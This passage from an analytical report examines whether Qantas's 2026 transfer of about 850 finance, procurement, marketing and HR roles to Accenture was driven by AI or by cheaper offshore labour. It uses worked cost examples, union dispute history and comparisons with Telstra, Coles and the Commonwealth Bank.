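The reply closest to Hudson's own argument is that Qantas has to standardise its office work before software can do it. The state of its old systems makes that plausible. A handover could also help in a way she did not mention in her reported remarks, by forcing Qantas to write down rules that experienced staff keep in their heads. A clerk who has paid the same suppliers for fifteen years knows which invoices need a second approval and what to do when a delivery record is missing. A new worker would need those rules in writing, and so would an AI agent. Qantas may have put off documenting them for years.

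There is little evidence that standardisation is the reason Qantas is transferring the work. The airline has shown that its systems need standardising, but it has published no plan to do this before the move. Contractors often take over a process as it stands and improve it afterwards. If Accenture does that here, standardisation cannot be the reason for the transfer. Qantas could also document its own rules without moving the work to India.

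Another reply is that Accenture has tools and experience that Qantas lacks. *Qatar Airways flies in Accenture to lead group-wide AI transformation* (2025) describes a programme called AI Skyways, in which the two companies design and deliver AI projects across the airline. Its stated aims are to improve customer experience, operational efficiency and group performance. This is good evidence that Accenture can sell AI work to an airline, but it is weak evidence that Accenture can automate an accounts department. Accenture's upfront investment in Qantas's data platforms would be better evidence if either company had disclosed its size.

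Qantas has AI projects of its own. iTnews' *Qantas is building a group-wide AI capability* reported plans to redesign the airline's website around a conversational assistant, use data to predict aircraft maintenance and adjust prices continuously. It also reported that Qantas's technology and digital expenses rose 12 per cent in one year. Most of this work, like the Adelaide centre's, concerns passengers and aircraft, so Qantas may well have good software engineers but nobody who knows how to automate procurement, though it could still buy the tools to do so and keep the department.

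The third, less familiar reply is that AI may make work easier to hand to people far away. Hudson is not reported to have made this argument. An AI assistant with access to all of Qantas's purchasing rules can answer a new employee's questions at any hour, draft emails in the company's usual style and catch errors that an experienced employee in Sydney would have noticed. Training would take less time and the new team would make fewer mistakes. AI would then have helped cause the job losses in Mascot by making the replacement workers good enough, without itself replacing anyone.

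In that case, Qantas could truthfully link the job cuts to AI, but the explanation would be awkward to give its staff. No public evidence shows that this happened at Qantas. The same assistant would also make the Sydney clerk more productive, so the argument works only if AI helps newcomers more than experienced staff. That is plausible for work that depends mainly on knowing the rules.

### A worked example

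Nobody has published what the 850 roles cost now or what Accenture will charge. An example with assumed figures can still show how much of the saving is likely to come from automation and how much from cheaper workers.

If each role costs Qantas A$130,000 a year in Australia, including salary, superannuation and overheads, the 850 roles cost A$110.5 million a year. If Accenture charges A$40,000 a year for the same role, moving all 850 would reduce the annual cost to A$34 million, a saving of A$76.5 million.

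If Accenture automated 30 per cent of the roles and passed on the entire saving, Qantas would save another A$10.2 million a year, for a total of A$86.7 million. About 88 per cent of that would come from moving the work and 12 per cent from automating it. This example assumes the software costs nothing, so it overstates automation's share.

If Qantas instead keeps every role in Australia and automates 30 per cent of them, it saves A$33.2 million. That is more than three times what the same automation saves after the move, because each eliminated role costs A$130,000 instead of A$40,000. To save A$76.5 million this way, Qantas would have to automate about 69 per cent of the work. AI agents are now good enough at office tasks that automating this much invoice processing is conceivable, but doing so in four departments at once would be ambitious.

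The split in savings between automation and cheaper labour depends partly on which is counted first. If automation is counted first, it saves A$33.2 million, and moving the remaining 595 roles saves A$53.6 million. This raises automation's share of the same total from 12 to 38 per cent, but even then cheaper labour accounts for most of the saving.

The assumed contractor price matters more, and A$40,000 could be too low once Accenture adds its overheads and profit.

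| Assumed contractor price per role | Saving from moving 850 roles | Extra saving from automating 30% afterwards | Share of work to automate in Australia to match the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$40,000 | A$76.5m | A$10.2m | 69% |
| A$70,000 | A$51.0m | A$17.9m | 46% |
| A$100,000 | A$25.5m | A$25.5m | 23% |

If Accenture charged A$91,000 per role, Qantas would save as much by moving the work as by automating 30 per cent of it in Sydney. If Accenture charged more, Qantas would save more by automating in Sydney, provided it could. The unions' account therefore depends on Accenture charging much less than the work costs in Australia, which is likely but unconfirmed.

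The example also shows how offshoring can discourage automation, because replacing cheaper workers saves less money. A tool that costs A$50,000 a year for each role it replaces would save money in Sydney but lose money in India if the Indian role costs A$40,000. Accenture can partly offset this by using one tool for many clients, which lowers the cost per role, and Qantas could write automation targets into the contract. Without either, the move might delay automation.

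### Transition costs

Qantas will have to pay for the move before it saves anything. It will owe redundancy payments to people who leave and will probably pay two teams during the handover. The closest published figure is the A$33 million that Qantas's annual report (2026) records for redundancies from organisational restructuring in 2025–26. The entry doesn't include the number of people, so it can't provide a cost per person for the Accenture deal.

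Suppose instead that each role costs A$100,000 to move, counting redundancy pay, training and the overlap between the teams. The one-off cost would be A$85 million, and Qantas would recover it in about 13 months at the A$40,000 contractor price. If the move cost twice as much, Qantas would need a little over two years. Seven full years of savings would total A$535.5 million before the cost of the move. The real total would be lower because Qantas is moving the work in stages.

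This gives Qantas a direct answer to Gal. On these assumptions, moving the work would pay for itself within three years, so it would be worthwhile even if software then took over all the jobs. A company can sensibly hire people to do work that it expects to automate. But by giving this answer, Qantas would concede most of what the unions allege, because the move pays for itself through lower labour costs.

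### What the company's finances explain

Qantas had good reason to want this kind of saving, because its net profit fell by nearly a fifth in 2025–26 even though its revenue grew. The usual explanation is fuel, which cost A$5.7 billion that year, up A$721 million, according to the annual report. Fuel prices reached record levels in the last four months of the year because of the conflict in the Middle East.

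Operating expenses excluding fuel rose by more in dollar terms, up A$956 million to A$15.2 billion. Qantas attributed the increase mainly to airport and aviation charges and general inflation. An airline has little control over those charges or the price of oil, but it can reduce its own office costs, which may make offices an attractive place to cut.

In August Qantas expected to spend A$3.6 billion on fuel in the first half of the new financial year, according to Australian Aviation's *Iran war costs Qantas $420m in 2026 financial year*. The Bull reported that the estimate had since risen to A$3.75 billion, about two-thirds of what Qantas spent on fuel in the whole previous year. On 6 November, four days before it announced the job cuts, Qantas said it would keep adjusting fares and capacity in response to fuel costs, Xinhua reported.

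The Accenture deal is small compared with these sums. The assumed saving of A$76.5 million is half of that revision to a half-year fuel estimate, and about 0.5 per cent of annual operating expenses excluding fuel. It would still add nearly four per cent to underlying profit, but the first changes are due only by mid-2027, too late to help with the current half-year's fuel bill. Expensive fuel probably made Qantas keener on savings, but the airline was already interested in AI, having created the post of chief AI officer before fuel prices jumped.

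Qantas's accounts also show a motive to save money, but they would look the same whether it hoped to do so through software or through lower wages. The company was profitable, but in August it dropped a planned share buyback because fuel costs had absorbed the surplus capital meant to pay for it. It still approved a final dividend of A$300 million. Its capital spending, at almost A$4 billion, slightly exceeded the cash it earned from operations, and its net debt rose from A$5.0 billion to A$6.2 billion, in the middle of its target range.

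### The share price on the day

Qantas shares rose 6.34 per cent to A$9.90 on 10 November. The Bull attributed the rise to both the job cuts and a sharp fall in oil prices, with Brent crude down to US$91 a barrel.

A rough calculation suggests the deal alone cannot easily account for the rise in Qantas's share price. The shares gained about 59 cents each. Qantas has about 1.5 billion shares, judging by its profit and earnings per share, so its market value rose by roughly A$890 million. In the worked example, seven years of savings come to about A$535 million before tax and the cost of the move. For the deal to explain the whole rise, investors would have had to expect much larger savings, or savings that last well beyond the contract.

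Oil may not explain all of it either. Qantas had hedged about 85 per cent of its fuel, meaning it had bought financial protection against price changes. Hedging can limit how much an airline gains when oil gets cheaper, depending on the type of contract. Qantas uses options, some of which let it benefit from a fall. Its shares had also gained about 21 per cent in four weeks, most of it before the announcement.

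Investors value a dollar saved by cheaper labour as highly as a dollar saved by software, so even a precise figure for how much the deal contributed to the rise would not settle the argument about AI. An analyst's estimate that separated the two kinds of savings would be more useful, but neither The Bull nor Novaknown cites one.

### Cost and AI as joint motives

AI is one way to cut costs, and companies mostly automate office work for that reason. Much of the public argument nevertheless treats cost and AI as rival explanations for the job cuts. In August, Hudson said of rising costs that "transformation will help us manage these increases", including through more use of technology and AI. Transformation is Qantas's name for its programme of savings and new revenue. Proof that Qantas wanted to save money would therefore not show whether AI drove the cuts.

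Cheaper labour is the main alternative to AI as a source of savings. On the assumed figures, cheaper labour alone could have paid for the deal, but we can't tell from this whether Qantas would have signed it without the prospect of AI.

Savings from cheaper labour and from automation can also depend on each other. The money saved on wages by offshoring could fund the rebuilt data platforms that automation needs. Expected automation could also lower the contract price before any AI is installed. Suppose Accenture would have charged A$50,000 a year per role for staff alone, but bid A$40,000 because it expected to automate part of the job and need fewer people. Across 850 roles, Qantas would save an extra A$8.5 million a year from the first day. To an outsider, the low price would look like the result of cheap labour, although part of it would come from the automation Accenture expected.

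If something like this happened, Hudson could honestly say that AI shaped the decision. Calling AI the main cause would still be an exaggeration, because the expected automation would contribute A$8.5 million of a A$76.5 million saving. The discount would have to be much larger, or the wage gap much smaller, for AI to be the main cause, as many people understood from Qantas's announcement.

### Whether the move needed AI

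Qantas was cutting office jobs under pressure from fuel prices long before AI was a plausible explanation. Breaking Travel News' *Qantas to cut 1,000 jobs by year end* reported that an internal email in 2006 told staff 1,000 more management, support and administration positions would go by the end of the year. The airline said a rise in its annual fuel bill to A$3.8 billion was central to the board's discussions that week. It now expects to spend about that much on fuel in six months.

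The ASU also responded then much as it has now. Linda White, who held Scott Cowen's current post of assistant national secretary, called the cuts a "cloak and dagger way of moving jobs offshore" and said Qantas had done it before and would do it again. But White was making a prediction, and the report does not establish that Qantas sent those 1,000 jobs abroad. The episode is therefore better evidence that the airline tends to cut office staff when fuel is expensive than that it tends to move their jobs offshore.

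iTnews' *Qantas calls time on IBM, Fujitsu in tech modernisation* reported that IBM, Telstra and Fujitsu ran much of Qantas's basic technology for decades, from hosting its systems to the computers on employees' desks. That was technology support rather than accounting, and the report does not say how much of it was done overseas. Still, Qantas was able to outsource essential office services without AI. More recently, the supermarket chain Coles agreed to move several hundred corporate roles to Accenture and, according to Novaknown, cited the need to keep its costs low.

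So the move did not need AI, which helps the unions' case. But Indian labour was also cheap in 2006. In their reported remarks, the unions have not explained why 850 finance, procurement, marketing and human resources jobs stayed in Australia for another twenty years if the wage gap is enough to explain the decision.

Something must have changed, and AI is one possible cause. Hudson's account fits this history if Qantas had always found the transfer too disruptive and now thinks it has to rebuild the departments anyway. But fuel also became much more expensive, Qantas committed to a very large order of new aircraft, and office workers got used to colleagues they meet only on a screen. Accenture may also have offered a better price than anyone had before. The twenty-year delay is therefore some evidence that cheap labour doesn't explain everything, but only weak evidence for AI in particular.

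### The undisclosed facts that matter

A few numbers from the contract would be better evidence of AI's role than any further statement about the pace of change. One is the number of people Accenture will employ to do the work. If it employs about 850 people in India and Australia and that number hardly changes for seven years, the deal is ordinary outsourcing. If the team starts at 850 and shrinks to 500, that would support Qantas's account that automation will come later. If Accenture needs only 500 people from the first day, redesign or software has already removed much of the work, which would support Hudson's argument more strongly than anything she has published.

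The contract price over time would be just as useful. In the worked example, Qantas pays A$34 million in the first year, and 30 per cent automation reduces that to A$23.8 million. If the price starts low and stays flat, the savings come from cheaper labour. If it starts close to Qantas's present costs and falls steeply, they come from later improvements, probably including automation. But the price could stay flat despite automation if Accenture keeps the gains as profit, so it is most useful alongside the number of staff.

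Automation targets in the contract would show what Qantas and Accenture expect AI to do. A serious target would name a process, a share of the work and a date, such as software handling 60 per cent of supplier invoices without human help by the end of 2028. Accenture would also face a penalty for missing it. If the contract contains targets like that, Qantas has bought automation and is using people in India until the software is ready. A contract with only a general promise to explore AI would mean Qantas has bought labour and may or may not get automation later.

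Qantas's comparison of its options would be the most direct evidence. A company considering a deal of this size would normally estimate the cost of keeping the work in Sydney, with and without new software, and compare it with the contractor's offer. AI can hardly have driven the decision to move the jobs if nobody at Qantas estimated the cost of automating the work in Australia. If Qantas did, and found automation slower or more expensive, Hudson would have an answer to Gal.

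## Did Qantas go back on assurances it had given the union?

Qantas has published neither the contract nor a comparison of its options, so its staff have to judge its explanation partly by how reliable its earlier statements have been. The ASU accuses the airline of breaking an assurance from August 2026. The union also says Qantas refused to protect jobs from AI during pay talks a year earlier.

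### The 2025 bargaining

In February 2025 Qantas and the ASU began negotiating a new enterprise agreement, a legally binding deal on pay and conditions. The union put Qantas's offer to a ballot in late August. *Qantas frontline staff to vote on new enterprise agreement* (Nelson, 2025) reports that the union's public complaints then were about pay, rosters and the undervaluing of women's work. Scott Cowen said members wanted real change written into agreements "because words and good intentions alone are simply not enough".

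The talks continued until December, when about 60 per cent of voters accepted a deal covering some 3,600 ASU members. The deal raised pay by 14 per cent by 2028 and restricted short-notice roster changes, Nelson (2025) reported in *Qantas front-line staff win ‘significant’ pay rise*. The article also mentions "job security protections" but does not describe them, and Cowen listed only gains in pay and rosters. He warned even then that the union would "not stand by while jobs are outsourced and offshored".

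The union's claim about AI came later, in February 2026, when Angus McFarland of the ASU said that "just six months ago" Qantas had "refused to provide any protections for our members against job losses due to AI". That would place the refusal around the time of the first ballot. Cowen made a similar complaint in May. Qantas is not reported to have confirmed or denied the refusal, and neither side has published the clause the union wanted. The ASU may have asked for a ban on redundancies caused by AI, which few employers would accept, or for something more modest, such as a right to retraining.

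If Qantas did refuse to give an assurance, that refusal did not break one, but it left the union without a written guarantee on AI. When the ASU later heard that Qantas had no plan to offshore jobs, it had to rely on the kind of words that Cowen had called insufficient a year earlier.

A clause against job losses "due to AI" might not have helped much with the Accenture deal. Qantas would have had a reason to describe the change as ordinary outsourcing, and the ASU would have had a reason to blame AI, the reverse of the explanations they gave in November.

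The parties signed the agreement in January 2026, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Qantas and Union at Loggerheads Over Job Security in AI Era* (2026). The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, has since moved 133 QantasLink customer service staff onto it with the ASU's support, as FairWorkMate's *Application by Qantas Airways Limited* (2026) records. The union says the agreement obliges Qantas to consult on job cuts. But Cowen complained in May that Qantas had refused to include "consultation requirements" in its recent agreements. He may have meant requirements specific to AI, because the two statements would otherwise conflict.

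### The December restructure

Qantas announced a reorganisation of its senior leadership in early December 2025, about a week before the news that staff had accepted the pay deal. It put Rachel Yangoyan in charge of technology, AI and "transformation", and she reportedly later ran Project iQ from that post. Hudson told staff that the changes supported investment in AI, according to *Qantas job losses confirmed as airline reshuffles leadership team* (Braddish, 2025). She also said that leaving the post of chief customer officer unfilled "supports our continued discipline on costs", according to *Qantas Domestic CEO takes command of QantasLink* (Nelson, 2025). Qantas therefore linked the changes to both AI and cost cutting nearly a year before the Accenture deal, although Hudson did not say that AI would replace anyone.

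In the same email, Qantas told staff that the new leaders would review their teams to make sure the company was "structured as efficiently as possible in corporate head office roles". Antrobus and Kirk quoted that line in *Up to 50 job cuts expected in Qantas head office* in February, when staff were about to learn the results of the review. They reported that Qantas had also reassured most employees that their day-to-day work would not change.

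### The February dispute

On Wednesday 18 February 2026, Qantas told staff at its Mascot headquarters that it was ending 30 roles in areas including freight, crew support, finance and airport services. The airline said it was simplifying its management structure. It informed the ASU the same day and arranged to meet the union the following Monday.

McFarland gave a different reason for the cuts, saying members had arrived at work that Wednesday to hear "effectively that their job had been replaced by AI" and that they had four weeks to find another. The word "effectively" suggests that he was summarising what members had understood rather than quoting a manager. When The Sydney Morning Herald asked for more detail, the union would not say which AI tools it believed Qantas was using.

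Qantas denied any link between the cuts and AI, but left open whether other technology had contributed. This makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears, because the two sides may mean different things by "AI". For example, if new workflow software had taken over some of a manager's approvals, the manager could reasonably call it AI and Qantas could reasonably disagree. Both the union's claim and Qantas's denial remain unsupported, and without the name of a system or a list of tasks, nobody outside the company can tell which description is closer.

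The ASU also asked whether these cuts were the first of several rounds. Qantas replied that no further jobs should go as part of the restructure announced in December. The Accenture deal doesn't strictly contradict this limited assurance, because Qantas presents the deal as a separate programme. But a worker in the finance team who heard the assurance in February could easily have concluded that the cuts were over.

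McFarland threatened to lodge a dispute with the Fair Work Commission unless Qantas immediately backed away from the announcement and began "genuine consultation". Croft reported that the Monday meeting went ahead to settle redundancy payments and see which staff could move to other roles. Qantas said it would consider them for jobs the restructure had created and for vacancies elsewhere in the group. The union questioned whether these would be genuine offers with suitable work, pay, responsibility and shifts.

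The two sides met again on 25 February. The next day, as Qantas announced its half-year profit, Cowen said the union had proposed keeping the affected staff in their jobs and that talks would continue that week, according to *‘Greedy’ Qantas slammed for bumper profits amid layoffs* (Nelson, 2026). He accused Qantas of "announcing job cuts first and consulting stakeholders later". The union could have made the same complaint in November. Cowen was more guarded about AI than McFarland. He warned against "any move" to replace head-office staff with AI without testing and consultation, but did not say that Qantas had made one.

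The outcome of the dispute is not publicly known. Press coverage of the talks seems to stop on 26 February, and neither side appears to have announced a settlement or a case at the Commission. The four weeks that McFarland mentioned would have ended in mid-March. In May, Cowen spoke of head-office jobs that Qantas had "already removed", so the union probably did not save all of them, but it is unknown how many of the 30 workers found other roles at Qantas.

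### The May letter and the figure of 400

Cowen wrote to Hudson in May after she told investors about Qantas's use of AI. He asked for "urgent engagement" on the AI systems Qantas was using or planned to use, their likely effect on the workforce, and how the airline would consult and protect affected staff. He accepted that new technology could bring operational benefits. In an accompanying statement, he said workers should share in the gains and should not have to learn from the press what would happen to their jobs.

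Cowen overstated Hudson's remarks by describing them as linking AI to headcount reduction. Her reported point was that AI's value did not come only from employing fewer people. But he was right to ask about planned AI projects and their effect on jobs, because a full answer would have had to cover the Accenture proposal if Qantas was already considering it. It is not public when Qantas's talks with Accenture began or whether Hudson replied. Three months later, the members did learn about Project iQ from the media.

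In the same statement, reported by Nelson, Cowen said the airline had "already removed 400 head office roles this year". The aviation news service ch-aviation (2026) then gave the figure without attributing it to the union, which appears to be how a report came to put Qantas's head-office losses in 2026 at 400.

The number closely matches a rumour from the previous December, when posts on The Aussie Corporate, a website for office workers' gossip, suggested that up to 400 executives could lose their jobs before Christmas. Micallef's *Qantas confirms major executive shake-up as hundreds of jobs face the chop* reports that Qantas would not give a total but said it was significantly lower than that. In February Antrobus and Kirk expected about 50 head-office cuts, and reports of the dispute gave a figure of 30. Sharecafe's *Qantas Job Cuts Loom Amid Restructure* said that "hundreds" of employees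 were about to learn their fate, but many of them may have been told they were staying.

Qantas's accounts suggest that the total could have been well above 50. The company recorded A$33 million for restructuring redundancies in 2025–26. Divided among 50 people, that is A$660,000 each, which is hard to believe even if several were executives, while 400 people would average A$82,500, a believable figure for long-serving office staff. However, the A$33 million covers the whole group and may include cuts outside the head office. The 30 roles may also have been only those that concerned the ASU, with managers outside the union's coverage leaving separately.

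The figure of 400 is unconfirmed, and Qantas had rejected a similar number in advance. It is safest to say that Qantas cut at least 30 head-office roles in February and has not published the total.

### Who blamed AI, and when

In February Qantas denied the union's claim that AI was behind job cuts, but in November it attributed cuts to AI itself, which the union called a cover for offshoring.

Neither Qantas nor the ASU has strictly contradicted itself. Qantas's denial concerned 30 roles in a management restructure, and its November explanation concerns a different programme. It never said that AI would not affect other jobs later. The ASU's February claim was about what its members had heard from their employer, and its November claim is about the employer's motive.

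The ASU had also voiced its suspicion before the Accenture deal. In May, Cowen said he wanted to make sure that AI did not become "a high-tech smokescreen for further job slashing", while his letter described Qantas's use of AI as a programme of "major workforce change". By November, the union had therefore held for at least six months both that AI was changing jobs at Qantas and that it could become a cover for cuts. Its suspicion of a cover story was not a response to Qantas finally agreeing with it about AI, though the union has never explained very clearly how the two views fit together.

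Both sides look inconsistent in the evidence they expect. In February the ASU blamed AI but would not give details or name a single tool, and Qantas rejected the claim. In November Qantas made its own claim about AI without publishing a list of tasks that software would take over, and the ASU now wants a detailed explanation. If both had to name the system, the tasks and the date, the union's February claim would fail, and Qantas's November claim would be incomplete until the company published a timetable for automation.

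Qantas's change of position matters more, because the airline knows its reasons for cutting the jobs, which the union has to infer. If AI had no part in ending finance roles in February but had made redesigning the finance department urgent by November, Qantas should be able to say what it learned in between, but it has not done so publicly.

### What each side said in August

At the start of August, newspapers reported on Project iQ, the plan to move up to 1,000 office roles to India through Accenture. Australian Aviation credited the story to The Australian, but a reprint, *‘No decisions have been made’ on offshoring, Qantas says* (Nelson, 2026), credited the Australian Financial Review, as did Information Age. The Nightly said the plan was meant to cut costs and bring in more AI. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, relayed a report that Hudson and other senior executives were involved.

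Qantas confirmed that it was talking to Accenture. The dispute over what Qantas promised the union depends on small differences in wording, some of which later reports left out.

| Who | Wording in August 2026 | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Financial Review, as cited by Information Age | "Advanced discussions" about moving up to 1,000 roles | Whether Qantas had approved anything |
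| The Nightly | Roles "already been identified as possibly suited to outsourcing" | Who had identified them |
| Qantas's spokesperson | "No formal agreement is in place and no decisions have been made" | What Qantas wanted to happen |
| ASU, on what Qantas told it | "No plan to offshore any Australian jobs" | Who said this, and whether in writing |

Information Age reported that Qantas had "denied job losses are on the cards", but the statement it quoted contains no denial. The spokesperson described the talks as early, mentioned thousands of new operational jobs and pointed to the technology hub in Adelaide, but did not say that the office jobs were safe. Qantas may have told the outlet more than it quoted, or the outlet may have read the statement as more reassuring than it was, as many employees probably did.

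The August reports proved largely right. Three months later, Qantas announced a deal with the same contractor, covering the same kinds of work and sending most of it to the same country, and the 850 job cuts fell within the reported "up to 1,000". A fairly detailed proposal therefore probably existed in August, but this does not show that Qantas had already decided to accept it.

### "No plan" and "no decision"

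A company can spend a year preparing a deal, choose the contractor, list the jobs and still say truthfully that it has made no decision, as long as nobody with the authority to commit it has done so. Qantas's public position could have remained true until very shortly before it signed, so staff could learn almost nothing from it about how likely the deal was.

Saying there is "no plan" rules out more than saying nothing has been decided, because a plan can exist before a decision. For example, a tenant who has shortlisted flats and collected quotes from removalists but has not signed a lease can honestly tell the landlord that nothing is decided. Saying there is no plan to move would be misleading.

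As reported, Project iQ had an executive in charge, a likely contractor and a set of departments. Most people would call that a plan. Executives often use the word more narrowly, for something the board has approved and the company intends to carry out. In that sense, Qantas could have been considering the proposal without having a plan. If someone at Qantas did use the phrase, the airline could probably defend it as literally true, but it was a poor choice of words for staff whose jobs were in the proposal.

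Both phrases describe the present and are not promises, since a company with no plan in August can form one in September. A promise would have been something like "we will not offshore these jobs". Cowen treated the statement as a promise, demanding that Qantas "stay true to these commitments" and warning of a "broken promise" if it did not. But the union was also calling on Qantas to rule out offshoring, which would have been unnecessary if Qantas had already done so. Cowen also said it was "not in dispute" that the airline was considering Accenture's proposal, so the ASU knew the jobs were at risk, whatever Qantas had told it.

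The public evidence therefore does not support the charge that Qantas broke a promise. A charge that Qantas misled the union is more plausible, but it would require proof that Qantas said "no plan" and that the people who said it, or who told them to, knew the proposal was further along. The Financial Review's description of "advanced discussions" supports this charge, while Qantas's description of "early-stage discussions" weakens it. The announcement came only 14 weeks after the August statement. That is quick for a seven-year contract covering 850 jobs if the talks had only just begun, though an eager buyer and an experienced contractor could perhaps manage it.

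Qantas also had ordinary reasons to say little. Publicly committing to a deal before agreeing on the price weakens a company's negotiating position, and announcing job cuts that may never happen frightens people needlessly. Qantas did confirm Accenture's name when the press asked. But these reasons only justify declining to comment on the future of the jobs, not telling a union that there is no plan.

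### Whether the assurance exists in writing

Nobody has published a written version of the assurance, and the ASU has not said publicly who at Qantas spoke to whom. Cowen said in August that Qantas "has informed that there is no plan", which could describe anything from a formal letter to a phone call.

The accounts also differ on who received the assurance and what it covered. In August Cowen spoke of what Qantas had told the union, but in November, according to Australian Aviation, the ASU referred to assurances that employees had received. Information Age reported in August that Qantas had said there were no plans to "cut or offshore" jobs as part of any agreement. If so, any redundancies under the deal would conflict with what Qantas said, even where Accenture keeps the work in Australia. Only the offshoring would conflict with a narrower assurance that jobs would not be sent overseas.

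These differences are small and may come from journalists' paraphrasing. Qantas may well have given the union and staff the same message. No reports show Qantas disputing the union's account in August, when several outlets printed the quotation beside the company's own statement. That is modest evidence for the ASU, because if Qantas had given no such assurance, it would have had good reason to correct the record before signing with Accenture. But press offices often leave union claims unanswered, particularly reassuring ones.

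### What Qantas has said since

In its reported November statements, Qantas did not mention the assurance that there was no plan or explain what had changed. Xinhua reported that the airline promised to consult employees and unions before determining "individual outcomes". That promise covers what happens to each worker, not whether the deal goes ahead. If Qantas had made no decision in August, it could have discussed the deal with the union then. The ASU's surprise in November suggests that it did not, or at least not in any depth.

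Hudson's reason, the pace of AI, cannot by itself explain how Qantas went from having no plan to having a contract, because the airline had given much the same reason for the talks in August.

The simplest explanation is that the negotiations succeeded. In that case, Qantas probably knew in August that it might send several hundred jobs to India but was still working out the terms. Its public statement would have been accurate, and the reassurance the ASU says it received would have been true only in the narrowest sense of "plan".

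## What comparable job cuts and labour market data show

Several other large Australian employers cut office jobs or moved them abroad in 2026 and gave different reasons. Two of them, Telstra and Coles, also chose Accenture.

### Telstra's AI venture

Telstra and Accenture launched a data and AI joint venture in January 2025. *Qantas, Coles turn to Accenture for AI push and offshore jobs* (Maguire, 2026) described it as a seven-year, A$700 million project to speed up AI adoption and automation. The partners also wanted it to build AI tools, improve staff skills and modernise Telstra's data platforms (Croft, 2026, *Telstra, Accenture to cut 209 jobs for data and AI venture*). Qantas expects much the same from Accenture, also over seven years.

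Thirteen months after the launch, the venture proposed to cut 209 jobs. Capital Brief's *Telstra to axe 209 roles from AI joint venture with Accenture* reported that the venture would eliminate some of the jobs and move others to its team in India, but could not say how many would move. Croft added that the venture planned to hire fewer people offshore than it cut. People Matters' *Telstra-Accenture JV to cut around 200 jobs* reported that the venture wanted to streamline delivery and improve cost efficiency. Jose and Chen wrote in November that Telstra had cut jobs from the venture and that some of the work had gone to India, so at least part of the plan went ahead. Neither company appears to have published how many jobs were eliminated and how many moved, or how much of Telstra's work the venture has automated.

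This gives the unions at Qantas only moderate support. After a year, the most visible result of a partnership created for AI was a smaller Australian team and some work in India, with cost as a stated reason. The venture was also letting data and AI staff go nine months before Hudson said Qantas could not hire such people fast enough. But the venture expected to need fewer people in total, which lower wages alone don't explain. Better tools or the end of the set-up work might explain it.

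Telstra announced other cuts in the same week, separate from the AI venture's 209. Information Age's *Telstra to axe 800 more jobs, move some roles to India* reported 631 proposed redundancies in the division that serves businesses and governments, with 254 new roles under the control of the Indian technology company Infosys. HRD's *Telstra flags hundreds of job cuts in fresh restructure* put the further losses at about 440 across two divisions.

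The telecommunications union, the CWU, objected to all of it. Its *Telstra's Mass Offshoring Gamble* (2026) accused Telstra of replacing Australian expertise with "cheaper overseas labour" under the cover of corporate restructures. The ASU makes nearly the same accusation against Qantas, with AI as the alleged cover.

### Coles and the same deal without AI

Coles announced its deal with Accenture on 7 August 2026, days after the press reported Qantas's talks with the same company. AAP's *Coles to offshore hundreds of jobs in Accenture deal* (2026) reported that some jobs in finance, human resources, marketing and technology would move to Accenture's offices overseas and in Australia. Coles said that customers expected personalised digital services and that it needed "access to the global skills and resources" to provide them. None of the company statements AAP quoted mentions AI.

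Coles is the closest case to Qantas's. It hired the same contractor three months earlier, for three of the four kinds of work that Qantas is moving first, and made similar promises about redeployment and creating jobs in Australia. If Coles could justify such a deal without AI, Qantas probably could have too.

AI may still have played a part at Coles. The company said it was strengthening its "technology, digital and specialist capabilities", which could easily include AI. Its explanation is also not obviously more candid than Hudson's, since Australia has plenty of people who can process invoices.

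### Employers that gave other reasons

Woolworths, Coles's main rival, said in June that it would send hundreds of finance, human resources and IT jobs to Asia. Its reason, quoted in The Nightly, was to "remain competitive with the rapid expansion of international players". National Australia Bank (NAB) said in May that it would hire another 1,000 people in Vietnam and India, and the University of Sydney noted that the bank workers' union expected cuts to NAB's Australian staff. Jose and Chen found that other companies had also cut staff at home while expanding in Asia, without explicitly mentioning AI.

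Woolworths had the same incentive to blame AI that Gal described, but it cited competition instead. Large companies can evidently offshore work without blaming AI, so it is a little harder to assume that Qantas mentioned AI only for appearances.

The software companies Atlassian and WiseTech attributed job cuts to AI. Information Age's *AI is reducing job vacancies in these Australian industries* (2026) named both among technology companies that had shed jobs while spending more on AI. Press coverage does not describe either as handing the same work to a contractor, so their cuts look more like what a reader expects from an "AI job cut". But a company can cut staff to pay for AI as well as to replace them with it. Software companies also spend most of their money on people who write and support code, which AI now does very well, while it is less able to do the work of an airline's procurement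 desk.

### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot that answers calls and handles simple questions. These jobs were among 90 it planned to cut, according to *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025). *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (Cyber Daily, 2025) quoted a spokesman as saying the bank's technology was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help".

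The Market Online reported that the bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. That is about 44 calls a week for each of the 45 workers, or nine a day. To free up 45 full-time staff working 38 hours a week, those calls would have to average about 50 minutes. The bank may have expected other savings, but on the call figure alone the plan looks doubtful, even if the bot had worked perfectly.

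The Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that its members had reported that calls were increasing, and that Commonwealth Bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union said the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission.

The bank reversed the cuts in August. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The bank apologised and let the workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role in the bank and leaving. *CBA Reverses AI-Linked Job Cuts, Apologizes to 45 Staff*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, said another hearing was due the following week,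 so the bank seems to have reversed the cuts before the Commission ruled.

Evidence about workload appears to have decided the matter. The bank's public statement does not mention calls, but *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarises an Australian Financial Review report, said the bank conceded that workloads had risen. Staff only had to show that calls were still coming in, without proving the bank's motives or examining the software.

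The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, called the episode a case of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs", according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The public facts fit a mistake at least as well, since the bot existed and the bank seems to have overestimated it. There is little evidence that offshoring was the real cause. Particle.news reported that the union accused the bank of hiring for similar roles in India at the same time, which the bank disputed.

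The victory was also limited, since by November 2026 Information Age was listing the Commonwealth Bank among the companies cutting jobs while investing more in AI.

### Whether Qantas workers could obtain the same result

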